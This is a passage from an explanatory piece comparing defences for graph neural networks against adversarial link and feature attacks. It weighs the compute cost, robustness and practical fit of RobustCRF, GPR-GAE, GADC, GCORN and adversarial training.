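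Training on the small benchmark graphs can take far less than an hour. Xue and colleagues measured total times on Cora of 6.9 seconds for GADC and 10.3 seconds for HANG-quad, another trained defence. RobustCRF adds more time than either to a single prediction, although the times come from different machines. Someone who can retrain a model of this size therefore has little reason to choose RobustCRF to save time. Adversarial training takes longer because it can run for up to 3,000 rounds of 20 attack steps each, or about 60,000 steps, not counting any attacks on the validation nodes. On OGB-arXiv it can take hours.

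GPR-GAE requires both kinds of computation. Xue and colleagues measured a total of 29.5 seconds on Cora but didn't give the time for a single prediction, which can be roughly estimated from the published design. For each link, the purifier multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers by a matrix with 512 columns, once in each direction. With 5,278 links and five rounds, that makes about 55 billion multiplications, over 200 times as many as a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units needs. A graphics card doing ten trillion multiplications a second could finish them in about 6 milliseconds. Real software would be slower, but GPR-GAE should still respond far faster than RobustCRF.

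### When to use which

People who can't change or retrain a model have to work with its inputs or outputs. If they have a clean graph of the same kind, the evidence favours training GPR-GAE and putting it in front of the model. Without one, they can try a Jaccard filter if the nodes have suitable features, or a method that combines predictions on altered copies of the graph. RobustCRF is an option if they can wait for its 31 runs, but it is unlikely to give much protection against a determined attacker.

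For someone who controls training and has clean data, GPR-GAE still looks better than adversarial training if the main concern is heavy attacks on links. Adversarial training is easier to justify when the attacker can make only a few changes at each node, or when the system can't include a second network. Neither defends against altered features. GCORN was designed to, but overall it did no better than an undefended GCN in the PGD tests above.

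A defence against poisoned training data has to act before or during training. GADC is a reasonable candidate given its results, and so are filters that clean the graph before the classifier learns from it.

RobustCRF is poorly suited to graphs that change often. The GPR-GAE purifier and adversarially trained models can both handle new nodes without retraining, and Lee and Park tested both on nodes that were absent during training. If the graph changes so much that retraining becomes necessary, the purifier needs a recent clean graph but no new labels. Operators can also replace the classifier and keep the purifier. When responses must be very fast, a training-stage defence is safer because even a fast purifier adds some delay.

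The two kinds of defence can also be used together, but the published combinations add little. Adding RobustCRF to GCORN gives the highest accuracy on CiteSeer under PGD, but only by 0.04 points. Putting GPR-GAE in front of a self-trained GCN rather than an ordinary one raises clean accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%, but accuracy under the heaviest PRBCD attack stays about the same, going from 61.3% to 60.8%. Lee and Park didn't put their purifier in front of an adversarially trained model, the most obvious combination. Doing so might help with the false links that the purifier misses, especially if the classifier were trained on purified graphs.
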